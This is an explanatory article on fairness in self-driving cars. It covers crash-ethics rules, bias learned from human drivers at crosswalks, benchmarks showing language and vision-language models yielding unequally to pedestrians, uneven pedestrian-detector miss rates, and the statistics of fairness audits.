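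Noothigattu and colleagues meant their system to act only when neither technical ways of avoiding the crash nor legal rules had settled the matter. They also hoped to add ethical principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever the principles left open.

### Rules first, learning later

Goodall proposed a similar combination in 2014, with three phases to introduce as the technology improved.

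In the first phase, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on a set of public rules. These might include preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and protecting vulnerable road users first. A numerical safety measure would settle cases that the rules left open. Goodall suggests starting with the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, such as those used to choose who receives an organ transplant. Using these estimates could bring age back into the decisions, even if none of the rules mentioned it.

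Even these rules can conflict. The first-phase system is supposed to minimise overall damage, which favours path A in the example, but protecting vulnerable road users first favours steering towards the van. Goodall's fallback when rules conflict is to brake and evade, which doesn't settle whether the car should evade towards the cyclist or the van.

In the second phase, a neural network would learn from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near misses. People would score the possible actions with no time limit, because Goodall wants the software to learn what they believe is right. A panicking driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network that copied drivers could learn to do the same. The rules from the first phase would still limit what the network could do.

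Waymo uses part of this structure, a learned driving model with a separate layer of safety checks, but it hasn't described a set of ethical rules that constrains the model.

In the third phase, the car would explain its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall expected this to rely on techniques that extract readable rules from a neural network. He conceded that such rules don't represent every decision accurately, so an investigator could receive a clear explanation that is wrong.

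The proposal leaves most of the ethical choices to the people who write the rules. It is closer to a process for reaching agreement than to a planner that anyone could test. But it addresses Goodall's concern that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, where outsiders might discover it only from long-term crash trends.

### Exact numbers, loose agreement

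Explicit weights let an inspector look for that kind of preference before any car is on the road. If a planner counts its occupant's risk twice, the number 2 appears in the code. A critic can also calculate in advance when a weight will shift danger from a child to a cyclist, which is much harder with a network that turns video directly into a path. The inspector still has to calculate which path the weights select, because γ looks harmless in the code.

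A weight looks more exact than the agreement behind it. Most people may agree that a car should account for both total risk and fairness, but no survey or moral theory shows that the two should have equal weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example, and a manufacturer might be tempted to keep them because they look neutral.

A designer can partly correct for this by testing a range of values instead of defending one. The designer would run the planner through a large set of realistic scenes with every combination of weights that informed people seriously propose, then publish how often the chosen path changes. If it rarely changes, the disagreement about weights has little practical importance. If it changes often, as it does with the weight given to the child in the three-path scene, the public should get to debate that weight before an engineer sets it.

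## What driving models learn from human drivers and human text

A model that learns to drive from recordings or text has no hand-written weights for an inspector to examine. It can pick up both useful habits and people's prejudices from these sources. For example, a useful habit of experienced drivers is to slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may run after it. A model can learn to do the same from recordings of drivers braking for balls, or from texts that advise it.

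### How habits get into a model

A model trained to imitate drivers responds to whatever helps it predict what they did. That includes a ball rolling into the road, but also a pedestrian's skin colour if the drivers braked less for people of some skin colours.

A model can pick up a feature that the data don't label or obviously show. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues warn in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022), a survey of research on robots that learn, that a robot trained on the paths people walk could come to encode gender, even if a person looking at those paths couldn't tell men from women. They also describe a problem that can arise without prejudice. Training favours whatever is common in the data, so a model that has seen few wheelchair users may predict their movements badly.

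*Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes methods that infer a reward function from recorded driving instead of copying the drivers' paths. The result resembles a planner's cost function, but its weights come from drivers' behaviour. If drivers took more risks around some pedestrians, the inferred penalty for endangering those pedestrians would be lower.

A model can also exaggerate a habit it learns from drivers. Suppose drivers stop for 55% of people in one group and 45% in another, and nothing else in the scene helps predict whether they stop. A model that always takes the most likely action will stop for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

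Engineers have good reasons to add models trained on text. Fleets have recorded few burning vehicles, but many people have written about them. Language models learn from such text, and vision-language models also learn from images. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that produces written reasoning about a scene along with a path. Compared with a version that produced only paths, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation.

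But text about pedestrians also contains stereotypes about them. What people write may differ from how they drive, so a language model's biases may not match those of drivers.

### How drivers treat people at crossings

The best-known evidence of prejudice among drivers comes from Portland, Oregon. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three white men take turns at a marked mid-block crossing. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. Each stepped up to the kerb, faced the traffic and waited for a car to stop.

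Over 88 crossings, the Black men waited 32% longer on average than the white men. An average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men and 0.98 passed the white men (project report, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014). The first car stopped slightly less often for the Black men, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had entered the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy. It also used only six pedestrians at one crossing. If one man stood a little further back or made less eye contact, his 15 crossings could shift his group's average.

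In a follow-up study, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) included women as well as men as pedestrians and used a crossing elsewhere in the city. They tested drivers' yielding there before and after the city painted stripes and put up signs. They recruited 12 pedestrians for each phase, but two of the three Black women dropped out of the second.

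| Portland experiment | Crossings | First car stopped (white, Black) | Average wait (white, Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked crossing, 2013 | 88 | 56%, 49% | 7.4 s, 9.8 s |
| Unmarked crossing, 2015 | 319 | 3%, 2% | 27.6 s, 28.1 s |
| Same crossing with markings, 2016 | 409 | 59%, 49% | 8.3 s, 8.5 s |

The larger experiment again found a gap in how often the first car stopped, this time borderline significant, but it did not reproduce the longer wait that people usually quote. The unmarked crossing provides little evidence for or against prejudice, because hardly any drivers stopped there for anyone.

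Kahn and colleagues also recorded where cars stopped. The new markings included a line about three metres before the crossing. Drivers stopped behind this line in 52% of crossings by white men and 55% of those by white women, but in only 29% of those by Black men and 33% of those by the remaining Black woman. This was the clearest difference in the experiment, and a model trained on those drivers could learn this difference even if the model stopped for everybody.

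Coughenour's *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* compared how Las Vegas drivers responded to one Black woman and one white woman over a little more than 120 crossings, in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. At the richer site, significantly more cars drove through the crossing while the Black woman was already in the road. Overall, 20.6% of motorists failed to yield to her in the crossing, compared with 2.9% for the white woman, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield*. Failing to yield to someone already in the road puts them in danger, but with only one woman in each group, the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them.

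Together, these studies make it likely that some American drivers yield less readily to Black pedestrians, though the size of the gap is uncertain. They also don't show how large the gap is in carmakers' driving recordings, which may come from other cities or professional drivers.

Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane, a habit worth keeping. A model trained on ordinary traffic could learn both to wait for someone with a cane and to drive past a Black pedestrian who is waiting to cross.

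A car could even pick up drivers' prejudice on the road without identifying anyone's skin colour. Goddard and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have passed the Black men because the car ahead did. In 2024, a Washington Post columnist found that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports Waymo's reply that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't yield. There is a safety reason for this, because a pedestrian who steps out in front of a stopped car may be hit by one in the next lane. But if human drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, a car that copies them will too.

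### FairYield's two tests

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models treat some pedestrians differently from others. Its benchmark, FairYield, has one test for language models, which read about a scene, and another for vision-language models, which see a photograph. Both tests use a collection of 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian.

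For the text test, the researchers chose 3,346 images of people close to the car who began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers deleted mentions of gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They then added a detail about the pedestrian, such as "wheelchair user", "Muslim" or "wealthy", and asked each model whether to stop. They kept the rest of the scene the same, so they could attribute a changed answer to the added words.

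| Language model | Typical stop rate | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; 61% for women; 92% with no gender given |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; at least 99.6% for all other disability labels |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men; lower for some disability and age labels |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | About half a percentage point between some religions |

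Qwen-3's 10% rate for "paralysed" is alarming, but it has at least two possible explanations. The scenes describe someone trying to cross, often on foot, so "paralysed" may contradict the rest of the description. The model may also have inferred that a paralysed person couldn't step out. Neither explanation would excuse driving on, and neither applies to "nonspeaking" or "ADHD", which also had some of Qwen-3's lowest rates. If anything, a pedestrian's attention disorder is a reason to drive more carefully.

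The scoring may make some gaps look larger than they are. Yoldas and colleagues counted the model's more probable answer as its decision, so if a detail lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% in every scene, the stop rate falls from 100% to zero. A car that acted on the more probable answer would show the same drop, but a small adjustment to the model might correct this.

Merely adding a sentence can also change a model's answer, so some of the drop from 92% to 61% may come from mentioning gender at all. Comparing women with men is fairer. Qwen-3 still stopped significantly less often for women. GPT-4o's half-point gap was also statistically significant, but only because the test was so large. That gap would mean five more failures to stop per thousand encounters.

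The vision test is harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's skin colour changed. Instead, they asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. They kept the images for which the model answered yes, then asked whether the car should stop. They separately asked the model to guess the pedestrian's age, skin colour and other features.

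This test covered Qwen-2.5-VL, Qwen-3-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and SPHINX. It excluded GPT-4o because that model refused to guess people's features. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and 0% of those it classified as dark-skinned. Qwen-3-VL chose to stop for 35% of those it classified as female and 28% of those it classified as male.

The low stop rates are as worrying as the gaps. Each model had already accepted that the car needed to stop, yet the typical stop rate ranged from 30% for Qwen-3-VL to 1% for LLaVA-NeXT. None of these models could safely decide on its own when to yield, and it is unclear how much a bias in such inconsistent answers would carry over to a competent driving system.

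The skin-colour result also depends on the model's estimates of skin colour. A person photographed at dusk may look darker and be harder to see, which could produce the same pattern. The rate also did not change steadily with skin colour, since it was higher for people classified as "brown" (6%) than for those classified as "medium". SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white, the opposite of what would be expected from the Portland experiments.

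The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence about where the biases come from. Qwen-2.5-VL's answers resemble the behaviour of Portland's drivers, but SPHINX's don't. Drivers yielded more to people with a cane, while Qwen-3 yielded less to people described as disabled. The models may have learned some of these differences from text, or unusual descriptions may confuse them.

All the models except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave them still images or short texts and no driving-specific training, and none of them controlled a vehicle. FairYield shows that a general-purpose model can bring unequal treatment into a car, but it doesn't show that any car on the road treats people unequally.

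### Language models in crash dilemmas

Other researchers have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He calculated the same nine effects for each model as the original researchers had for people, then measured the distance between the two:

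D = √ Σ (m_k − h_k)²

Here m_k is the model's effect for attribute k, such as age, and h_k is the human effect. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models trained to reason at length before answering were also closer to the human results.

A shorter distance isn't always an improvement, although Takemoto calls it better alignment. The human effects include preferences for high-status people (about 0.3), fit people (0.2) and women (0.1). A model that matched the public on everything else but ignored these three features would have a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37, while one that also copied these prejudices would have a distance of zero. A designer who chose a model by this measure would be selecting partly for bias. Takemoto cautions that the measure represents average preferences, mostly from Western countries, not a universal moral standard.

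Models can also exaggerate human preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models and found that GPT-4 saved the woman about 70% of the time (an effect of 0.4), compared with about 55% for people (an effect of 0.1). Some Claude 3 models instead favoured people of low status.

Updates could reverse a model's preference. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (an effect of 0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. These models are now old, but any carmaker that relies on a supplier's model still faces the problem that test results for one version may not hold for the next.

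The answers also depend on details that should be irrelevant. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt can change how closely a model matches people. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines how telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age or political leaning can also change this match.

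The option to treat people equally changed most people's answers in Bigman and Gray's surveys, but it may have little effect on models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models the option of flipping a coin between two patients, and the models rarely took it. Designers therefore shouldn't use a language model as a substitute for asking the public.

Most of these tests use text, whereas a car has cameras. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same dilemmas as plain text, as a caption the model wrote from an image, and as the image itself. With text, most models became more willing to act as the number of lives saved rose. With images, that response often weakened. LLaMA-3.2-90B, for example, chose to act about 30 to 35% of the time whether acting would save one person and sacrifice ten or save ten and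 sacrifice one.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much of each model's behaviour in one trolley dilemma depended on the number of people, on who they were, and on a general tendency to act. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share due to who the people were rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, while the share due to their number fell from about 22% to below 5%. They interpret this as stronger demographic bias, but one share of a total can rise simply because another falls. In a separate experiment that varied one feature at a time, most preferences between groups shrank towards zero with images, including the preference for children over adults.

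A model's answers to text are probably a poor guide to what it will do with a camera image. Safeguards that work on text may not work on images either. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer the dilemmas as text but almost never refused when it received them as images.

*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model may choose between one life and five when the prompt gives only the numbers, but refuse once the prompt mentions protected identities. Such a refusal does not help in a moving car.

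The same study found that small models were biased against people labelled as criminals and larger ones were not, but the bias returned in models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Carmakers also train small models to imitate large ones. Waymo does this because its largest models are too big to run in a car. Its models are very different from those in the study, but the result is a good reason to test the small model that drives the car.

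### Removing prejudice without removing caution

Yoldas and colleagues measured bias but didn't test any way to reduce it. They suggest filtering out descriptions of people before the model decides, because models on average stopped more often when a pedestrian's features were missing or unclear. The strongest example is Qwen-3, which stopped 92% of the time when gender wasn't given, although Mistral stopped slightly less often without it. A filter would have details to remove, since the model that described the scenes mentioned gender in 258 of 3,346 cases without being asked to.

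A crude filter would also delete "child" and "blind", which are reasons to slow down. A better filter would replace such words with the facts that matter for driving. "A blind man" could become "a pedestrian who may not see the car", and "a six-year-old" could become "a pedestrian who may run out suddenly". The filter could delete "Muslim" and "wealthy" entirely. This works for a system that converts images to text before deciding, but a model that works directly from video still receives the person's appearance as input, and even when a feature is hidden, other features can act as proxies for it.

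Engineers can also correct the recordings by making some count for more than others. Suppose drivers yielded to 80 of 100 white pedestrians and 60 of 100 Black pedestrians in similar situations. If each of the 40 recordings in which a driver passed a Black pedestrian counts as 0.375 of a recording, the yield rate for Black pedestrians becomes

60 / (60 + 40 × 0.375) = 80%

This raises the lower rate. Moving both groups to the average of 70% would also make the rates equal, but the car would drive less considerately around white pedestrians.

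The drawbacks of reweighting depend on which features the engineers equalise. If drivers yield to 90% of children and 70% of adults, equalising by age would either remove the extra caution around children, which is worth keeping, or make the car stop for nearly every adult. Reweighting should therefore apply to skin colour and social status but not to age. Engineers should also compare only recordings with similar crossings, speeds and distances. Rare groups may have so few recordings that a handful get very large weights, and the model could copy one driver's mistake. Someone would also have to label pedestrians' skin colour, which raises privacy concerns.

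Waymo's training process offers another place to correct the data. When its automated critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the model on it. It could do the same for unequal yielding, but a critic that reviews one encounter at a time would miss most of it, because each decision not to stop may look reasonable on its own.

A related approach is to retrain a language model on chosen answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained models towards different moral preferences and then gave them self-driving dilemmas. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model that learns to give approved answers to written dilemmas may still treat people unequally when it sees them through a camera.

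Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, most simply through an instruction such as "treat all pedestrians equally". *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley dilemmas with different ethical instructions and found that asking for explicit reasoning often made models more decisive and more divided. Instructions clearly affect models' decisions, though perhaps not in the way intended.

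Activation steering, which Yoldas and colleagues mention as a possibility, works on the model's internal numbers instead. Engineers compare these numbers for scenes that differ in one feature and find the direction u in which they tend to shift. They then remove that part of the model's internal state h:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

where u has length 1. If the direction for "disabled" overlaps with the one for "moves slowly", removing it could make the car less patient with someone who needs more time to cross. Engineers would have to check that the car still slows for people with canes and wheelchairs as well as for children.

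Rules on top of the model are the most predictable remedy. For example, a car could be required to stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing whenever it can do so with gentle braking. Goddard and colleagues similarly suggested signals that pedestrians can activate to make stopping compulsory for human drivers. When stopping is left to drivers' discretion, prejudice can influence whom they stop for. One of Waymo's vice presidents gave Axios another reason not to rely on a single learned system, saying that even the best models still hallucinate.

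A rule like this needn't reduce legitimate caution if it only sets a minimum. The model could still slow down earlier for a child, but it could no longer drive past an adult it would otherwise have ignored. The main drawback is delay, because the car would also stop for people chatting at the kerb. Unnecessary stops also bring some risk of a rear-end collision. Companies have a commercial reason to resist such a rule. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes Waymo's cars becoming more assertive, including with pedestrians.

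The rule should also specify a minimum distance between the stopped car and the crossing, because drivers in Portland who yielded still tended to stop closer to Black pedestrians.

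## Testing the finished system for unequal treatment

A rule that makes a car stop for everyone at a crossing protects only the people the car detects in time. An audit of the complete system should therefore test detection before decisions. If a car detects wheelchair users half a second later than other pedestrians, it puts them in more danger, even if its planning software gives everyone's safety equal weight.

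### Whom detectors miss

Researchers usually test a detector on street images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The detector draws its own boxes, and a pedestrian counts as found if one of them overlaps the human-drawn box enough:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

The usual minimum is 50%. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians for whom no box meets it.

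The choice of minimum overlap between a detector's box and the correct box can decide whether a gap appears. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well eight detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in American street images. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that also penalises false detections. With a 50% minimum, scores averaged 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. With a 75% minimum, they averaged 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can make a car misjudge where someone is, but that is a smaller fault than missing them. The sample also included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000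 darker-skinned people and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detectors. The best 24 all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often, while the difference between women and men was not statistically significant. But the images contained only about 40 children. When every detector misses the same few children, their agreement is weak evidence of how often they would miss others.

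*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, testing eight detectors on 8,311 images with 20,115 people labelled by age. The first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones. In the later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, that gap is 0.44 points.

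Almost all of the original gap came from two detectors, which appeared to miss 39% of darker-skinned people. For the other six, the average gap was about a quarter of a percentage point. In the later version, the same two detectors missed about 5% or fewer at every level of image contrast. The original figure therefore probably came from an error in the analysis, but news articles still repeat it.

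The age gap persisted in the later version, where the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults. Because only 591 of the labelled people were children, Li and colleagues repeated the test after randomly removing up to 80% of the adults. The gap stayed between 13 and 30 percentage points for every detector. The imbalance in the test images therefore didn't create the gap, but this check can't show whether training on more images of children would close it.

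Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size, since detectors are worse at detecting small figures. A 1.15-metre-tall child 20 metres away looks as small as a 1.75-metre-tall adult about 30 metres away. A detector that can only find people once they look that big would detect the adult from about 30 metres but the child only from 20. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. It would stop about 11 metres short of the adult and one metre short of the child.

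Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs were apart or bent, as in walking. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, the usual view of someone crossing ahead of the car, than for people seen from behind. Hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by about 21 points, while hiding an eye, ear or nose raised it by about 5. The researchers didn't label age or disability, but detectors may miss small children more often because a parked car's bonnet can hide most of their body.

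| Comparison | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | Children missed 1.3 to 1.4 times as often (Brandão) | Children missed 20 points more often (Li and colleagues) |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.5-point gap (Li and colleagues, first version) | 0.44-point gap (later version) |
| Women and men | No significant gap (Brandão) | Women missed about 1 point more often overall and 3.5 points at night (Li and colleagues, first version) |

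An audit has to use the car's own settings. Detectors give each detection a confidence score, and software can ignore detections that score below a chosen cut-off. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0 to 0.75, one detector's performance gap between people with their legs together and everyone else grew from 4.6 to 15.7 points.

Audits should report each group's miss rate as well as the gap between groups. The most accurate detector in Brandão's comparison missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more children than the second most accurate detector did. Choosing a detector by its gap alone could leave children less safe.

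### Lidar, repeated images and cars on the road

These results all come from single camera images, but many robotaxis also use lidar and radar, and any car captures many images of a pedestrian as it approaches. Misses in those images aren't independent, because a small child standing still behind a van is hard to detect in all of them. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the child in ten consecutive images only about once in 3,700 approaches.

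Lidar provides its own light, so skin colour should affect its readings less than a camera's. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than camera-based ones on a widely used driving dataset. *USC* (2022) also rates lidar-based detectors as more reliable on safety-oriented measures. But people who were standing, sitting or lying down were harder to find than people who were moving, so detectors may be more likely to miss a wheelchair user waiting at a kerb.

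Clothing can also affect lidar. In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot's lidar returned incomplete shapes for people in very dark clothes, even close up. When one participant wore a reflective vest over black cotton, the lidar detected only the vest. The finding comes from one sensor on one robot, but it is a good reason to include black clothing in the audit, especially full-length religious dress.

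None of these studies tested a complete robotaxi. Jie Zhang, who worked with Li, told Government Technology (*Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*) that carmakers don't release details of their detection software, but that she expected it to have the same biases because companies usually build on the same open-source systems. Her guess is reasonable for a car that relies on similar camera models, but weaker for one with several kinds of sensor and its own software. The age gap is a strong reason to test deployed cars, but it doesn't show that any particular fleet misses children.

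For a complete car, the most useful measure is the distance at which it first reliably detects each person. Testers can compare that with the car's stopping distance. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) similarly weights missed objects by how critical they are for safety. Missing a child 15 metres ahead is far worse than missing an adult the car has already passed.

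### Writing down the expected differences

Once testers know whom the car detects late, they can test how it treats the people it detects. They should first write down which differences they expect and which would count as failures. Otherwise, they can explain away an embarrassing result.

Teams can easily skip defining the fairness conditions, which *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) describes as the start of the process. The researchers interviewed 22 people who worked on AI projects at a South American software company and found that fairness testing was mostly ad hoc. The projects included sign-language translation and facial recognition, not driving.

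For an encounter at a kerb or crossing, the table could look like this. Everything else in the scene stays the same, including how the person moves.

| What the testers change | Acceptable result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| An adult becomes a child | The car slows earlier, leaves more room or waits longer | Less caution |
| A pedestrian now carries a white cane | More caution | Less caution |
| A standing pedestrian becomes a wheelchair user | The same caution or more | Less caution |
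| A 30-year-old becomes a 75-year-old | The same caution or more | Less caution |
| Skin colour | No difference | A difference in either direction |
| Sex | No difference | A difference in either direction |
| Expensive clothes become shabby but equally visible ones | No difference | A difference in either direction |
| An adult becomes a child, but every path endangers someone's life | No difference, on the stricter reading of German law | Steering towards either person because of age |

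The table shows why a test shouldn't count every difference as bias. Suppose one car yields to 97% of adults and 99.5% of children, while another yields to 95% of both. A test that penalises any gap would rate the second car higher, even though it yields less often to both groups. The first car's manufacturer could pass the test by making the car yield to children less often.

Each row needs its own measures and limits. Testers who measure only yield rate would miss a car that stops for everyone but stops closer to Black pedestrians, as drivers in Portland did. They should also record how fast the car passes, how much room it leaves and how long it waits. Extra caution needs an upper limit, because a car that refuses to pass a wheelchair user on the pavement would block the street and draw unwanted attention to that person.

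Writing the table requires ethical judgments, such as whether the car may be more careful around older people who walk briskly. People from the affected groups should help write it, since a blind pedestrian may know better than an engineer which kinds of caution help.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a car yields to 97% of white pedestrians and testers want to know whether the rate for Black pedestrians is as low as 95%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means that if the true rates are equal, the test will wrongly report a gap 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the two-point fall if it exists. The number of encounters needed in each group is approximately

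n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yield rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 0.97 and 0.95, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

The test therefore needs about 3,000 encounters in total. Smaller gaps need many more, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| Yield rate in the second group, compared with 97% | Encounters per group |
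|---|---|
| 87% | About 110 |
| 95% | About 1,500 |
| 96% | About 5,300 |
| 96.5% | About 19,700 |

The same formula helps explain the uncertain results from Portland. In the first experiment, the first car stopped 56% of the time for one group and 49% for the other. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would have required about 800 crossings per group, and the experiment had 88 in total.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent. If each actor takes part in 50 encounters, that actor's posture or coat, for example, may affect all 50. Even a correlation of 0.02 between one actor's encounters would roughly double the number of encounters needed, to about 3,000 per group. Adding actors is therefore more useful than having the same few cross the road more times.

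Finding no significant gap doesn't prove that the car treats people equally, because the test may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of equality, testers should set the largest gap they would tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With 1,500 encounters per group and a 97% yield rate in both, the 95% interval would extend about 1.2 percentage points on either side of zero. That would rule out a two-point gap but not a one-point gap.

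### Why paired tests need fewer

A paired test runs the same scene twice, changing one personal feature of someone in it. The light, traffic and parked cars stay the same, so they can't create a difference between the two groups. Only scenes where the car's decision changes are evidence of a gap.

Suppose the car stops only for the white pedestrian in 2.5% of scenes, only for the Black pedestrian in 0.5%, and treats both alike in the rest. The overall gap is still two points, but about 590 scenes, or 1,180 runs, give the same power as 3,000 separate encounters. Pairing requires fewer runs because the two results in each scene are related. If the car behaved so erratically that one result did not help predict the other, pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

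Simulation makes it easy to create paired scenarios, but changing one feature can alter others by accident. A darker face may also contrast less with the background, and a simulated wheelchair user may glide sideways, which real wheelchair users don't do. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that such unrealistic changes can cause false positives. Testers should include control pairs, in which they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the pattern on a shirt. If the car changes its decision as often for the shirt as for skin colour, the result shows that the car is unreliable, but not that it is racially biased.

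FairYield tests language models on paired scenes, but Yoldas and colleagues compared the stop rates with chi-square tests, which treat the groups as unrelated. Ignoring the pairing probably makes the tests less sensitive to small gaps. McNemar's test, which compares how often the decision changes in each direction, suits paired results better.

Testers also need to check simulated results on a closed track with real sensors, because a simulator may not reproduce how lidar responds to black cotton. They can use dummies for the dangerous scenes and actors for the rest. They should also run the same scenes in simulation and see whether the car behaves the same way.

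### Tiny gaps and false alarms

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a fleet had a million encounters with each group, the difference between yield rates of 97.00% and 96.95% would be significant, though it amounts to only five more failures to yield per 10,000 encounters. That difference is serious if each failure forces a person already in the road to jump back, but hardly worth investigating if each one delays someone by a few seconds.

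Khoshkdahan and colleagues dealt with their huge sample by also reporting Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a gap that doesn't depend on the number of people:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They highlighted posture gaps with an h of at least 0.2. A fall in yield rate from 97% to 95% has an h of only 0.10, but it means the car fails to yield two-thirds more often. An effect size such as h doesn't measure how much harm a gap does, so testers should set the tolerable gap in practical terms, such as extra failures per thousand encounters, and set it lower where a failure could injure someone.

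Testing many groups also makes false alarms likely, even if the car treats everyone equally. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). FairYield's combinations of gender and disability produce 56 versions of each scene, which can be compared in 1,540 pairs. At the 5% level, about 77 of these comparisons would appear significant by chance.

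This doesn't explain Qwen-3's results, since nearly all of its comparisons were significant and many gaps were large. It is a better reason to doubt an isolated half-point gap in a model that otherwise treats people alike.

The simplest remedy is to choose a few main comparisons in advance and apply a stricter significance level to each. With ten comparisons, testers can use 0.5% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Detecting a fall from 97% to 95% then takes about 2,550 encounters per group. Testers can still examine other groups, but should treat any surprising gap as tentative and test it again on new scenes.

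### Combined groups

Testing one feature at a time can miss a group that gets much worse treatment. Suppose, with equal numbers in each group, a car has these yield rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White pedestrians | 97% | 93% |
| Black pedestrians | 93% | 97% |

The average is 95% for each sex and for each racial group, so separate tests of sex and race would show no difference. More often, disadvantages may add up. Yoldas and colleagues found that some of Qwen-3's lowest stop rates were for combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age.

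No audit can test every combination of traits on a track. Two sexes, five skin tones, three age groups and four kinds of disability make 120 groups, and at 1,500 encounters each, testing them all would take 180,000 encounters. Simulation can cover many of these, and testers can reserve the track for combinations with a plausible cause of failure. A child in a wheelchair, for example, is small, seated and often still, each of which could make detection harder. Darkness is worth adding, since the first version of Li and colleagues' study reported a larger age gap at night than by day.

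Existing image collections can't settle such cases. Wilson and colleagues' night-time test images included only 15 darker-skinned people. Their detector did better on those 15 than on the lighter-skinned people, but with so few, the result could easily be due to chance.

### What fleet records can add

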